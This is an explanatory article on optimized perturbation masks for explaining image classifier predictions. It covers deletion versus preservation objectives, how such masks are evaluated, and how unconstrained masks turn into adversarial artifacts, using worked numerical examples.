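# Optimized perturbation masks for explaining neural networks

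## What an optimized mask is

An optimized perturbation mask explains a single prediction of a neural network by marking part of the input. Depending on the question, this is either the smallest part whose removal destroys the prediction or the smallest part that preserves the prediction when the rest is replaced. The input is usually a photograph, and the marked part is a region of it. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the technique in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Earlier methods moved a fixed patch across the image, while theirs used a numerical optimizer to shape the region. Later researchers applied the idea to time series, text and the hidden layers of networks, and new variants for images were still appearing in 2026.

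### The classifier and its score

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one number for each category. Training on labelled examples sets the function's internal parameters, called weights, which then stay fixed. Much of the research on masks uses classifiers for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Such a network computes a raw value for each category, called a logit, and a final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Anyone who wants an explanation picks one of these logits or probabilities, such as the probability of "truck", and treats it as the score f(x) of the input x. Unlike the logit of "truck", its probability also depends on the logits of the other categories, so it can fall merely because the logit of "bus" rose.

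The score doesn't show which part of the image produced it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow. Their map of the evidence for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock, and they suspect that the training data had few black sheep. A user could not have worked this out from the probabilities alone.

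### The mask and the search for it

Almost no classifier accepts an input with holes in it, so removing a pixel has to mean putting something else in its place. Call the substitute r, the replacement: an input of the same shape as x that holds a flat grey, random noise, a blurred copy of the photograph or some other filling. The mask m assigns to each element of the input a number between 0 and 1, and the masked input is

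m·x + (1 − m)·r

with the multiplication running element by element. A mask value of 1 keeps the original element, 0 replaces it fully, and values in between mix the two. If a pixel has brightness 0.8, the replacement is a grey of 0.5 and the mask value is 0.25, the network receives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575.

Trying every mask is out of the question. Fong and Vedaldi used a grid of 28 by 28 cells for one of their networks, and even if each cell could only be on or off, that grid would allow about 10²³⁶ masks. Intermediate values make the problem tractable, because the score then changes smoothly as the mask changes and an optimizer can follow the slope. In its simplest form, for a region whose removal destroys the prediction, Fong and Vedaldi minimize

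λ·Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(m·x + (1 − m)·r)

where the sum measures how much of the image the mask removes and λ sets the price of removing it.

To minimize this quantity by gradient descent, the optimizer builds the masked input from the current mask and runs the network on it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, then gives the slope of the score with respect to each element of the masked input. Multiplying that slope by xᵢ − rᵢ, the amount the element changes as mᵢ goes from 0 to 1, gives the slope with respect to mᵢ. If the result exceeds λ, removing a little more of the element lowers the score by more than it increases the penalty, so the optimizer reduces mᵢ. Otherwise it raises mᵢ, up to the limit of 1. It then repeats these steps with the updated mask.

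Optimizing a mask works like ordinary training, except that the weights stay frozen and only the mask changes, and it is fitted to one input rather than many. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per image. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,000 steps in its standard setting, or about 40 seconds per image on a single graphics card. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) timed a smooth optimized mask at 4.7 seconds per image and a plain gradient map at 0.008 seconds on the same hardware, a nearly 600-fold difference that needs some justification.

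### Why a single gradient is not enough

The cheap alternative is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which takes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and displays its size at each pixel as importance. Fong and Vedaldi's objection to it is short. Take the simplest possible model, a linear one:

f(x) = w·x + b

The gradient of a linear model with weights w is w for every input x. A photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty wall would therefore get the same map, so the map cannot explain either photograph. The derivative with respect to the mask does depend on the input. Starting from the full image (every mᵢ equal to 1) and using zero as the replacement, the derivative for element i is wᵢ·xᵢ, which is large only where the weight and the input are both large.

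The gradient and the mask derivative can rank elements differently. Let w = (3, 1), x = (0, 2) and b = 0, so that the score is 2. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first element highest even though it is zero and contributes nothing to the score. The mask derivative is (0, 2), which correctly attributes the whole score to the second element. With a nonzero replacement r, the derivative becomes wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ), and these terms add up to f(x) − f(r). So even in the linear case the explanation depends on the replacement, because a mask explains why the score on x differs from the score on r.

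A single derivative with respect to the mask would be enough if networks were linear, but in a nonlinear network the slope at the full image can badly misstate the effect of removing part of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting the input to zero lowers the score from 0.993 to 0, yet the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the function has already flattened out. If the input is multiplied by a mask value m, the slope with respect to m rises to 0.41 at m = 0.5 and 1.84 at m = 0.2. An optimizer that takes many steps can use these steeper slopes. Fong and Vedaldi describe their procedure in these terms, as one that accumulates information over successive gradients.

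Gradient descent is a local search, so where it starts can determine which mask it finds. In the same example, suppose λ is 0.1. Removing the element entirely would add a penalty of 0.1 but lower the score by 0.993, a clear net improvement. Yet a descent that begins at m = 1 stays there, because the score's slope at that point is only 0.034, which is less than λ. A descent that begins at m = 0.5 reaches m = 0. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already removes a disc in the centre of the image, choosing the smallest disc that achieves 99 percent of the drop in score that blurring the whole image would cause.

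### Effects that single patches miss

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks, needs no gradient. It slides a patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. Sarpong and Commey point out that this measures what a region adds when the rest of the image is present and ignores every other combination of regions.

The omission matters whenever evidence is redundant. For example, a photograph might contain two dogs and have a score that behaves like x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, where each variable is 1 if the corresponding dog is visible and 0 if it is covered. The score is 1 with both dogs visible and stays at 1 when either is covered, so the occlusion map is blank, even though covering both lowers the score to 0. The opposite kind of interaction makes occlusion assign too much credit. If the score is x₁·x₂, covering either dog lowers it from 1 to 0,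 so occlusion credits each with a full point although the total score is only 1.

In principle, a mask over all elements does not have this blind spot, because the optimizer evaluates the score with many elements partly replaced at once. For the two dogs, the slope is zero at the full image, so gradient descent starting there would stall. At m = (0.5, 0.5), the slope is 0.5 for both dogs, and the optimizer can lower both mask values together. A larger patch would also have caught the pair if the dogs stood close together, but with a mask nobody has to guess the size and shape beforehand.

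Random masks are another way to hide many elements at once. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. It needs no access to the network's internals. Because RISE averages each pixel's score over many different surroundings, its result is less sharp than that of optimization, which searches for one particular combination. But Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that optimizing a single perturbation may produce an adversarial artifact, a pattern that exploits the network's response to unnatural images.

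*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how each removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarizes the result. Occlusion and Fong and Vedaldi's mask method both examine the prediction, but occlusion replaces features with zeros and gives each one its own number, while the mask method blurs them and selects a subset. A mask value of 0.7 is therefore not a 70 percent share of the credit, and mask values have no reason to add up to the model's score. Trędowicz and colleagues similarly ask readers to take their masks as compact sufficient evidence instead of as importance maps in the usual sense.

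### An explanation as a testable rule

Fong and Vedaldi argued that many existing heat maps looked convincing but rested on heuristics, so it was unclear what a bright spot meant. They proposed defining an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs, such as "the classifier outputs yes exactly when the image shows a robin" or "rotating the image does not change the output". They measured a rule's faithfulness by its error rate, which is how often its prediction fails over a stated distribution of images. Finding an explanation then becomes an ordinary learning problem of searching a family of rules for one that is accurate, simple and informative. For example, a rule that the output is insensitive to rotations of up to 30 degrees is more informative than one that covers only rotations of up to 5 degrees.

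A rule can also be local, covering only inputs near one given image. The gradient map is a local rule that predicts how any small change to the pixel values affects the score. A mask limits the edits to deleting parts of the image, which is closer to what people mean when they ask which part mattered. It gives a rule of the form "replace this region and the score collapses", which anyone with the image and the network can test by making the edit.

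Fong and Vedaldi compared their mask with a competing method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, on a photograph of a truck. The competing method had highlighted the rear bumper, but perturbing a box over the bumper raised the truck probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Perturbing a box that followed their mask strongly suppressed it. In a picture labeled "chocolate sauce", their mask fell on a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they edited the image by hand, removing the spoon hurt the score more than removing the jar, which was consistent with the mask. They guess that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and a look through some of the images seemed to confirm this.

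These examples are single photographs, and the truck comparison favours the mask because the optimizer had searched for the same kind of edit that the test used. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that masks tended to remove animals' faces before their feet, so they took 3,558 images with marked eyes and feet, from 76 animal classes, and compared the mask values at those points. In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes, which means the masks removed them more thoroughly. The ratio of the average value at the feet to that at the eyes was 3.82 for tigers but 1.07 for bison.

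### How researchers score masks

Papers in this literature share a few standard measures. Petsiuk and colleagues defined the deletion curve, which tracks the score as pixels are removed in order of decreasing importance, and the insertion curve, which tracks it as pixels are added in the same order to a blurred canvas. The area under each curve summarizes it, and a good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The pointing game measures agreement with human annotators. It counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, and reports hits as a share of hits plus misses. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the hole is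 hard to detect, and then measures the classifier's output without retraining it.

Deletion figures are easy to misread because authors use the same name for removing pixels in different orders. Removing the most relevant pixels first should make the score collapse, so a low area under the curve is good, while removing the least relevant first should leave the score high, so a high area is good. Rong and colleagues define both orders, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports both as "positive" and "negative" perturbation. Trędowicz and colleagues use both in a single paper, where one table gives a deletion area of 0.257 and lower is better, and another gives 68.1, on a percentage scale and for a different network, and higher is better. A reader who applied the usual convention that lower is better to the second table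 would mistake its best method for its worst.

Møller and colleagues add another variant, which removes the least relevant pixels first but plots the change in the output instead of the output itself, so lower values are better again. They show that, for a fixed replacement, the area under this curve is exactly one minus the insertion area. The curve is the insertion curve read backwards, so it contains no separate evidence. Figures that share a removal order can still disagree if they fill in the removed pixels differently. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on both curves depends heavily on this choice.

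## Choosing between deletion and preservation

Deletion and insertion curves evaluate a finished map by removing evidence or restoring it. Whoever sets up the optimizer faces the same choice earlier and must decide whether the mask should lower the classifier's score or preserve it. The two goals often select different regions of the same photograph and support different claims about the classifier.

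### Three objectives and what they establish

Write f[m] for f(m·x + (1 − m)·r), the score of the masked input. Then f[1] is the score of the original image and f[0] the score of the replacement on its own. Three objectives are in common use:

- deletion: minimize λ·Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f[m]
- preservation: minimize λ·Σmᵢ − f[m]
- hybrid: minimize λ·Σmᵢ − f[m] + f[1 − m]

The deletion objective penalizes every element the mask replaces, so the selected region is where m is near 0. The preservation and hybrid objectives penalize every element the mask keeps, so the selected region is where m is near 1. In the hybrid objective, the term f[1 − m] is the score when the selected region is replaced and the rest of the image is left unchanged.

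A successful deletion mask shows that the rest of the image is not enough to produce the prediction. The selected region is usually called necessary evidence, although the test shows only that the prediction depends on some part of it. A successful preservation mask shows that the region is sufficient evidence, because the prediction survives when r fills everything else. (Sufficient input subsets, or SIS, are the discrete counterpart.) The classifier may still have relied on other regions in the original photograph. A successful hybrid mask supports the claims that the region is sufficient and the rest of the image is not. All of these conclusions hold only for the replacement used.

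Authors disagree about what counts as success. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, judge a set of pixels by its effect on the classifier's label. A set is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original class when only those pixels remain, and necessary if masking them changes the class. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller subset of it is both. A set can be sufficient even when the classifier's confidence falls sharply. ResNet50 recognized a washbasin with confidence 0.6, and it still answered "washbasin" for the sufficient set, but with confidence 0.04.

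Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, call a set of features sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the average score within a tolerance ε of the original. They call it necessary if replacing it brings the average score within ε of the score the classifier gives when everything is replaced. The score with everything replaced need not be low. In their experiment on brain scans, the classifier gave the mean image a haemorrhage probability of about 0.64, so replacing all the necessary evidence lowered the score only to about that level.

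### A two-patch example

The two dogs that occlusion misjudged also show how the objectives differ. Suppose an image has two patches, x₁ and x₂, each visible (1) or hidden (0), and each selected patch adds a penalty of 0.1. If either patch is enough for the prediction, the score is max(x₁, x₂). If both are necessary, the score is min(x₁, x₂). The table gives the value of each objective for every possible selection, with the lowest value in bold.

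| Score | Patches selected | Preservation | Deletion | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max (either is enough) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | one | **−0.9** | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| | both | −0.8 | **0.2** | **−0.8** |
| min (both needed) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | one | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.1 |
| | both | **−0.8** | 0.2 | **−0.8** |

When either patch is enough, preservation keeps only one, since keeping the second would add 0.1 to the penalty without raising the score. Deletion has to remove both, because removing one leaves the score at 1. When the classifier needs both patches, preservation keeps both and deletion removes only one.

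The two objectives can both be correct and still select regions of different sizes. A preservation region smaller than the deletion region suggests redundant evidence, while a larger one suggests parts that work only together. If each of the two patches added 0.5 to the score, both objectives would select both patches. The hybrid also selects both patches whether the score is max or min, so its result does not distinguish redundancy from interaction.

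The smaller answer is also arbitrary. With the max score, keeping the left patch and keeping the right patch both give −0.9, so which one the optimizer keeps depends on its starting point. With the min score, deletion has the same tie. It marks one patch and leaves the other unmarked, even though the prediction depends equally on both.

The penalty on mask size can also make the two masks disagree. With the max score and a penalty of 0.6 per patch, removing both patches gives a total of 1.2, which is worse than the 1 for removing nothing, so the deletion mask is empty while the preservation mask still keeps one patch. It is worth checking that the deletion mask lowers the score and the preservation mask keeps it high before interpreting a difference between them.

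### Redundancy in real images

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, illustrate redundant evidence with a photograph of several seals. They used Fong and Vedaldi's optimization to find the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. The sufficient region contained part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier was over 90 percent confident in "seal" from that region alone, though Dabkowski and Gal think even a person would struggle to recognize it. The destroying region was much larger and covered the evidence for all the seals. SEAMS, the preservation method of Trędowicz and colleagues, likewise keeps only one or a few objects when a picture contains many of the same kind.

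This difference could matter a great deal in medicine. Bharti and colleagues optimized masks for a network that detects brain haemorrhages in CT scans. In the scans they display, the sufficient masks marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary masks marked at least part of every one. A doctor who relied on a sufficient mask to find every haemorrhage would miss some.

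Kelly and Chockler prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set of pixels must overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never undoes the classification. If the two sets had no pixel in common, masking the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible along with other pixels. A monotonic classifier would then keep its answer, so the masked set would not be necessary after all.

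However, image classifiers are not monotonic. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small subset of its pixels, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Adding the rest of the image changed it back to "ladybug". Two masks for the same prediction could therefore have no pixels in common even if both searches succeeded.

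Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that deletion generally gave sparser masks than preservation, which seems to contradict the results for the seals and the scans. They think this is probably because a small edit can change the output, for instance from one breed of dog to another, while evoking a class takes a lot of evidence. Their procedure fits this explanation, since it accepted a deletion mask as soon as another class became the most likely. Making "sea lion" the top prediction is easier than removing all evidence of a seal. Whether the deletion or the preservation region is larger therefore depends on both how redundant the evidence is and how far the score has to fall.

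### Which output to use as the score

A deletion mask can lower a class's probability by raising a rival class's logit, because the probability depends on every logit. Suppose the class being explained has a logit of 5 and its only rival has a logit of 2. The class probability is 1/(1 + e^(2−5)), or 0.95. If an edit raises the rival's logit to 7, the probability drops to 0.12, although the explained class's logit is still 5. A deletion mask optimized to lower the probability may therefore mark evidence about the rival instead of evidence for the class.

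In one example, Kelly and Chockler masked the complete set for "colobus", and ResNet50 then classified the image as "guenon", another monkey. The masked pixels had distinguished the two kinds of monkey, but the rest of the image still contained plenty of evidence for a monkey.

Using the logit removes this dependence but allows the opposite problem. If an edit lowers the two logits from 5 and 2 to 1 and −2, the probability of the first class remains 0.95. This edit would score well under a deletion objective that uses the logit, even though the classifier's prediction and confidence haven't changed. The probability is suited to explaining why the network chose "truck" over "bus", and the logit to explaining what raises the network's response to trucks.

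When Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper in an image of a truck, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, an increase of about 0.8 in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Either a rise of 0.8 in the truck logit or a fall of 0.8 in every other logit could have produced this change. The bumper counted against "truck" relative to the other classes, but we cannot tell from the two probabilities whether it suppressed the truck response or supported some other class.

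The choice between a probability and its logarithm also affects the optimizer's progress. The slope of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.001, while the slope of log p at the same point is 0.999. The logarithm therefore helps a preservation mask that starts from a nearly blank image and has to recover the class. Wagner and colleagues minimize −log p for preservation and p for deletion. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses the logit.

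The score can also be based on outputs other than a class probability. A vision transformer, the type of network used in many of the SEAMS experiments, represents an image by one vector per patch and one summary vector, the CLS embedding. Trędowicz and colleagues preserve any of these outputs by minimizing the squared distance between its values on the masked and original images. The patch and summary vectors describe the whole scene, so preserving them takes more of the image than preserving a single class probability. Averaged over ten images, the mask budgets for a small transformer were 1.7 percent of the image for the class probability, 6.3 percent for the patch vectors and 8.6 percent for the summary vector.

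Their photograph of a sundae shows the same thing within a single image. The network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask that preserved the first probability covered part of the white scoop, with a budget of 1.6 percent, and the mask that preserved the second covered the brown drizzle, with a budget of 1.4 percent. The mask for the summary vector covered both, with a budget of 10.5 percent.

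Matching the original output is also a different goal from maximizing the class score. In a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that keeping about 15 percent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. A mask that maximizes the score can push it above its original value by hiding evidence against the class. A loss based on the squared distance to the original output penalizes that increase.

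### The hybrid objective

Dabkowski and Gal introduced the hybrid because they wanted one region that was both sufficient and destroying. They minimize

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f[m] + λ₃·f[1 − m]^λ₄

where f is the softmax probability of the class, TV(m) is a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, and mean(m) is the average mask value, which acts as the area penalty. The logarithm punishes a selected region on which the classifier is unsure, and the last term punishes class evidence left outside it. An optimizer can minimize the whole expression separately for each image.

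The exponent λ₄ controls how thoroughly the mask removes evidence for the class from the region outside it. Dabkowski and Gal recommend a value below 1, such as 0.2. With an exponent of 1, lowering the outside probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces that term by only 0.009 before weighting. With 0.2, the reduction is about 0.15, so removing weak traces of the class still lowers the loss noticeably.

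Fong and colleagues use a simpler version, maximizing f[m] − f[1 − m] for a region of fixed size, and the later method iGOS++ also combines the two directions. Bharti and colleagues set the balance explicitly by multiplying the error in sufficiency by α and the error in necessity by 1 − α, then minimizing the sum. If the sum is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error is at most ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 and a sum of 0.1, each error is at most 0.2. With α = 0.9, the same sum limits the sufficiency error to about 0.11 but the necessity error only to 1, which is no limit when the model's output is a probability because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

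Requiring both properties usually makes the selected region larger. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, which ranked pixels by their causal influence instead of optimizing a mask, sufficient sets covered about 4 percent of the image on average. Sets that were complete and also reproduced the original confidence covered about 53 percent. A region that covers half the image may meet every requirement and still give the reader little idea of where to look.

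### Matching the objective to the purpose

Deletion is the natural choice for finding out what a prediction depends on, including unintended cues. A deletion mask identified the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture. Fong and Vedaldi list the spoon among the "minimally sufficient parts" of their images, but removing it cannot show that it is sufficient. To show that, they would have had to keep the spoon and blur everything else. Wagner and colleagues found a similar association using deletion. For pictures of hockey pucks, the optimizer could not change the predicted class without also deleting pixels of the players.

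Deletion is a weaker choice for locating whole objects. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect it to do well at this, since it finds the smallest salient part or a spurious cue. On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, their masks scored 37.5 percent in the pointing game, compared with 27.9 percent for always pointing at the centre and 51.0 percent for the best method they compared. Fong and colleagues later used preservation for the pointing game, which needs only one well-placed point, so missing a second object doesn't lower the score.

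Preservation is also well suited to finding out what the classifier accepts as an example of a class. Wagner and colleagues gave each colour channel its own mask values and found that preservation masks for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans mostly kept edges. To test the role of colour without a mask, they then swapped the colour channels of correctly classified photographs. On average, 8.3 percent of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3 percent of the minivans.

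When overlooking evidence has serious consequences, as with haemorrhages, deletion or the hybrid is safer, provided that the score has to fall close to its fully replaced value and not merely below a rival class's. The hybrid is convenient when there is room for only one mask per image. Running deletion and preservation separately takes two optimizations, but the difference between their masks gives information about redundancy that the hybrid loses. A quicker check is to compute f[1 − m] for a finished preservation mask, which takes one more pass through the network. If that score is still high, the classifier has other evidence outside the selected region.

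## Why an unconstrained mask becomes an adversarial pattern

The deletion, preservation and hybrid objectives all measure how far the score moves and how much of the image the mask selects. Neither quantity depends on whether the mask has removed an object or created a pattern that disrupts the network. When every pixel has its own mask value, an optimizer can often reach such a pattern more easily. This adversarial artifact lowers the loss without locating the evidence in the image.

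### From adversarial examples to masks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this can happen even in a linear model. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel i. This sum grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output.

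A mask allows less freedom than that. The masked input can be rewritten as

x + (1 − m)·(r − x)

which shows that the mask can only move a pixel towards its replacement and never past it. With a grey replacement, the optimizer can darken a bright pixel but cannot brighten it further. If the weights have no particular relation to the image, though, the one permitted direction lowers the score for about half of the pixels. The optimizer can change those and leave the rest alone.

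Wagner and colleagues used their separate masks for each colour channel to blend a completely black image with a grey replacement. Without a safeguard, the optimizer could make all four networks they tested predict any of the 998 target classes. The black image contained no evidence for any class, so the patterns behind these predictions came from the mask.

### A linear example with 50,176 pixels

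A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the score is linear and each pixel contributes either +0.001 or −0.001 relative to its replacement, with the sign chosen at random. The contributions nearly cancel, so the total is typically within about 0.22 of zero (0.001 × √50,176). The image contains no object, and no region matters more than any other.

A free mask can delete only the pixels with positive contributions. There are about 25,088 of them, so the score falls by 25.1.

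Now suppose the mask has 28 by 28 values, each controlling a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The 64 contributions in a block also mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √64 = 0.008. The largest possible fall comes from deleting only the blocks whose sum is positive. If the sums are normally distributed with mean zero, the average fall per block is 0.399 standard deviations, counting blocks left in place as zero. The total fall is therefore about 784 × 0.008 × 0.399 = 2.5. The image and the classifier are the same as before, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how finely the mask can select pixels.

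This restriction affects real evidence less, because neighbouring pixels of an object tend to push the score in the same direction. If the example also includes a 64 by 64 pixel object, aligned with the blocks, in which every pixel contributes +0.001, either mask can delete it and lower the score by 4.1. The object then accounts for only 15 percent of the total fall of 27.1 with the free mask, compared with 64 percent of the total fall of 6.4 with the coarse mask.

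The pattern can also be nearly invisible. If the free mask in the original example moves each positive pixel only 4 percent of the way to its replacement, the score still falls by 1.0. For a pixel that differs from its replacement by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of 0.012, or about 3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The area penalty does little to prevent this because it adds up 1 − m, so a 4 percent change to half the image is penalized no more than fully deleting 2 percent of it. In a real example from Dabkowski and Gal, a mask made barely perceptible changes to a photograph that the classifier had confidently labelled "tabby cat", and the classifier no longer recognized the cat.

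Real networks are not linear, and the linear account of adversarial examples is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along adversarial directions than along random ones, the opposite of what that account assumes. The example shows that many free parameters are enough to produce artifacts, but its numbers can't be used to predict how far a real network's score would fall.

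### The cup and the sky

Fong and Vedaldi published two artifacts from their experiments with GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In both cases, the network had classified the original photograph correctly with high confidence, and the optimizer was lowering the scores of the five most likely classes together.

In the first photograph, which shows a cup, the mask was optimized using flat colour, noise and blur together. It developed highly structured swirls along the rim, and the network stopped recognizing the picture correctly. The swirls don't show which part of a cup the network relies on.

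The second photograph shows a pole against the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a later review, identifies it as a maypole in the centre of the image. This time, the only replacement was a flat colour. The mask put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, although deleting the pole was the obvious way to destroy the prediction. A reader who took the mask as a map of the evidence would conclude that the network recognizes maypoles by the sky around them.

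The sky mask uses the same area and smoothness weights as Fong and Vedaldi's standard blur masks. This suggests that the replacement, as well as the penalties, helped keep the standard masks clean.

### Why flat colours and noise invite artifacts

Fong and Vedaldi found constant and noise replacements especially prone to artifacts because they make it easy to create sharp colour contrasts. For example, if a patch of clear sky has brightness 0.8 and the grey replacement is 0.5, a mask that alternates between 1 and 0 from one column of pixels to the next turns the smooth sky into stripes of 0.8 and 0.5. Any shape in the mask appears in the image this way, even where the photograph was blank.

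With blur, the same mask has almost no effect, because blurring a clear sky leaves it unchanged and every stripe would have the same value, 0.8. The mask can weaken detail that is already in the photograph, but it can add little pattern to a flat area. The photograph and its blurred copy differ around edges, which may be why the swirls in the first example followed the rim of the cup.

Noise adds fine detail everywhere. If the noise pattern stays fixed during the optimization, the mask can reveal only the specks that lower the score and keep the original pixels elsewhere. Drawing new noise at every step prevents this. This may explain why Dabkowski and Gal recommend a random colour with added noise to make artifacts slightly harder to produce, even though Fong and Vedaldi list noise among the riskier replacements.

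Blur does not give complete protection either, because it preserves the coarse layout of the scene. Trędowicz and colleagues randomly rotate, crop and recolour the masked image during optimization, partly to discourage masks that exploit what remains after blurring.

### Recognizing an artifact

Scattered specks are the most visible warning, since the evidence in a photograph usually forms connected regions. A regular grid is another. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so a pattern that works in one patch may work in many. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports a grid or checkerboard in perturbations optimized to fool a vision transformer, and suggests the patch encoding as a possible cause. Those were ordinary adversarial perturbations, not masks. Wagner and colleagues, however, saw a grid in their masks for ResNet50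 even with a defence against artifacts in place. A grid is therefore a sign that the network's architecture has shaped the mask, and a reason to test it further, but it does not prove that the whole mask is spurious. (Similar grids appear in some masks for hidden layers.)

Shifting the mask by a pixel or two is a more direct test. In the linear example, a free mask lowers the score by 25.1. Shifted by one pixel, it deletes positive and negative contributions in roughly equal numbers, so the score falls by around zero, give or take 0.16. A mask over the 64 by 64 object would still delete 98 percent of the object after the same shift.

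Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 exposes faint artifacts. A mask value of 0.96 becomes 1, so the image returns to its original state and the effect disappears. But rounding doesn't change an artifact already made of zeros and ones, such as the full-strength free mask in the linear example.

An artifact may also fail when the replacement changes. Replacing a pixel of brightness 0.6 with a grey of 0.5 darkens it, while a grey of 0.7 brightens it, so if the first replacement lowers a linear score, the second raises it. Trędowicz and colleagues optimized their masks with a fill made mostly of blur and then tried a plain grey fill. Averaged over ten images, the class probability was 0.934 with blur and 0.682 with grey. For a spaniel it fell from 0.932 to 0.341, while for a carousel it hardly changed. They attribute the drop to the loss of the coarse context that blur preserves, not to a defect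 in the optimization. A mask that fails this test supports a claim about only one replacement, whether or not it is an artifact.

Finally, repeated runs may produce different masks, because many patterns can fool the same network. This sign is the hardest to interpret, since redundant evidence, as with the two dogs, can also make the masks differ. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a mask is good either, because in the linear example every successful run would find the same meaningless set of positive pixels.

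Trędowicz and colleagues ran their method five times per image and measured intersection over union, the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. For the class probability, it averaged 0.62 between runs on a small vision transformer and 0.60 between runs on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Between the two networks it was only 0.13, so random variation in the optimizer does not explain most of their disagreement.

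### How often artifacts occur

Published experiments measure what unconstrained masks can do more than how often an ordinary run goes wrong. Wagner and colleagues report the highest success rate. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified with very high confidence and optimized a mask for a class that was not in the picture, usually the least likely one. Without a defence, this succeeded on every image for each of four convolutional networks. In one case, the masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with probability 1. With their defence, which filters the gradients, the success rate was at most 0.2 percent.

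This test made artifacts as easy as possible to produce by using separate masks for the colour channels, no area penalty and a target class for which an accurate mask should have been empty. It therefore doesn't show how much of a mask for the correct class is artificial. Masks for the correct class may also contain artifacts, though. When the target for the same agama photograph was "agama", the undefended mask was much sparser than the defended one, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that the optimizer had added structure of its own. An unusually small mask can therefore be a sign of artifacts.

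*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) measures artifacts in masks for the predicted class. An artifact is an edge that appears in the masked image but not in the original, and the "hallucination score" is the number of such edges divided by the number of edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18 classifier, masks with no smoothness constraint had extremely high scores, while very smooth masks scored close to zero. In one photograph of a barn, the unconstrained mask produced a second, artificial barn.

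The same experiment shows why a mask can score well by the optimizer's own criteria without being a good explanation. Kolek and colleagues also scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image's information it kept. When they measured information by entropy, the unconstrained masks scored highest, in part because they created evidence for the class that was not in the image.

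The hallucination score counts edges, so it misses artifacts that remove edges, and it does not measure the percentage of masks that fail. More recent work has not measured this percentage either. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) argues that dense masks can still reach adversarial solutions through their unconstrained degrees of freedom, but its experiments on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer compare finished masks instead of counting such failures. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still adds a smoothness penalty to suppress high-frequency noise in its masks.

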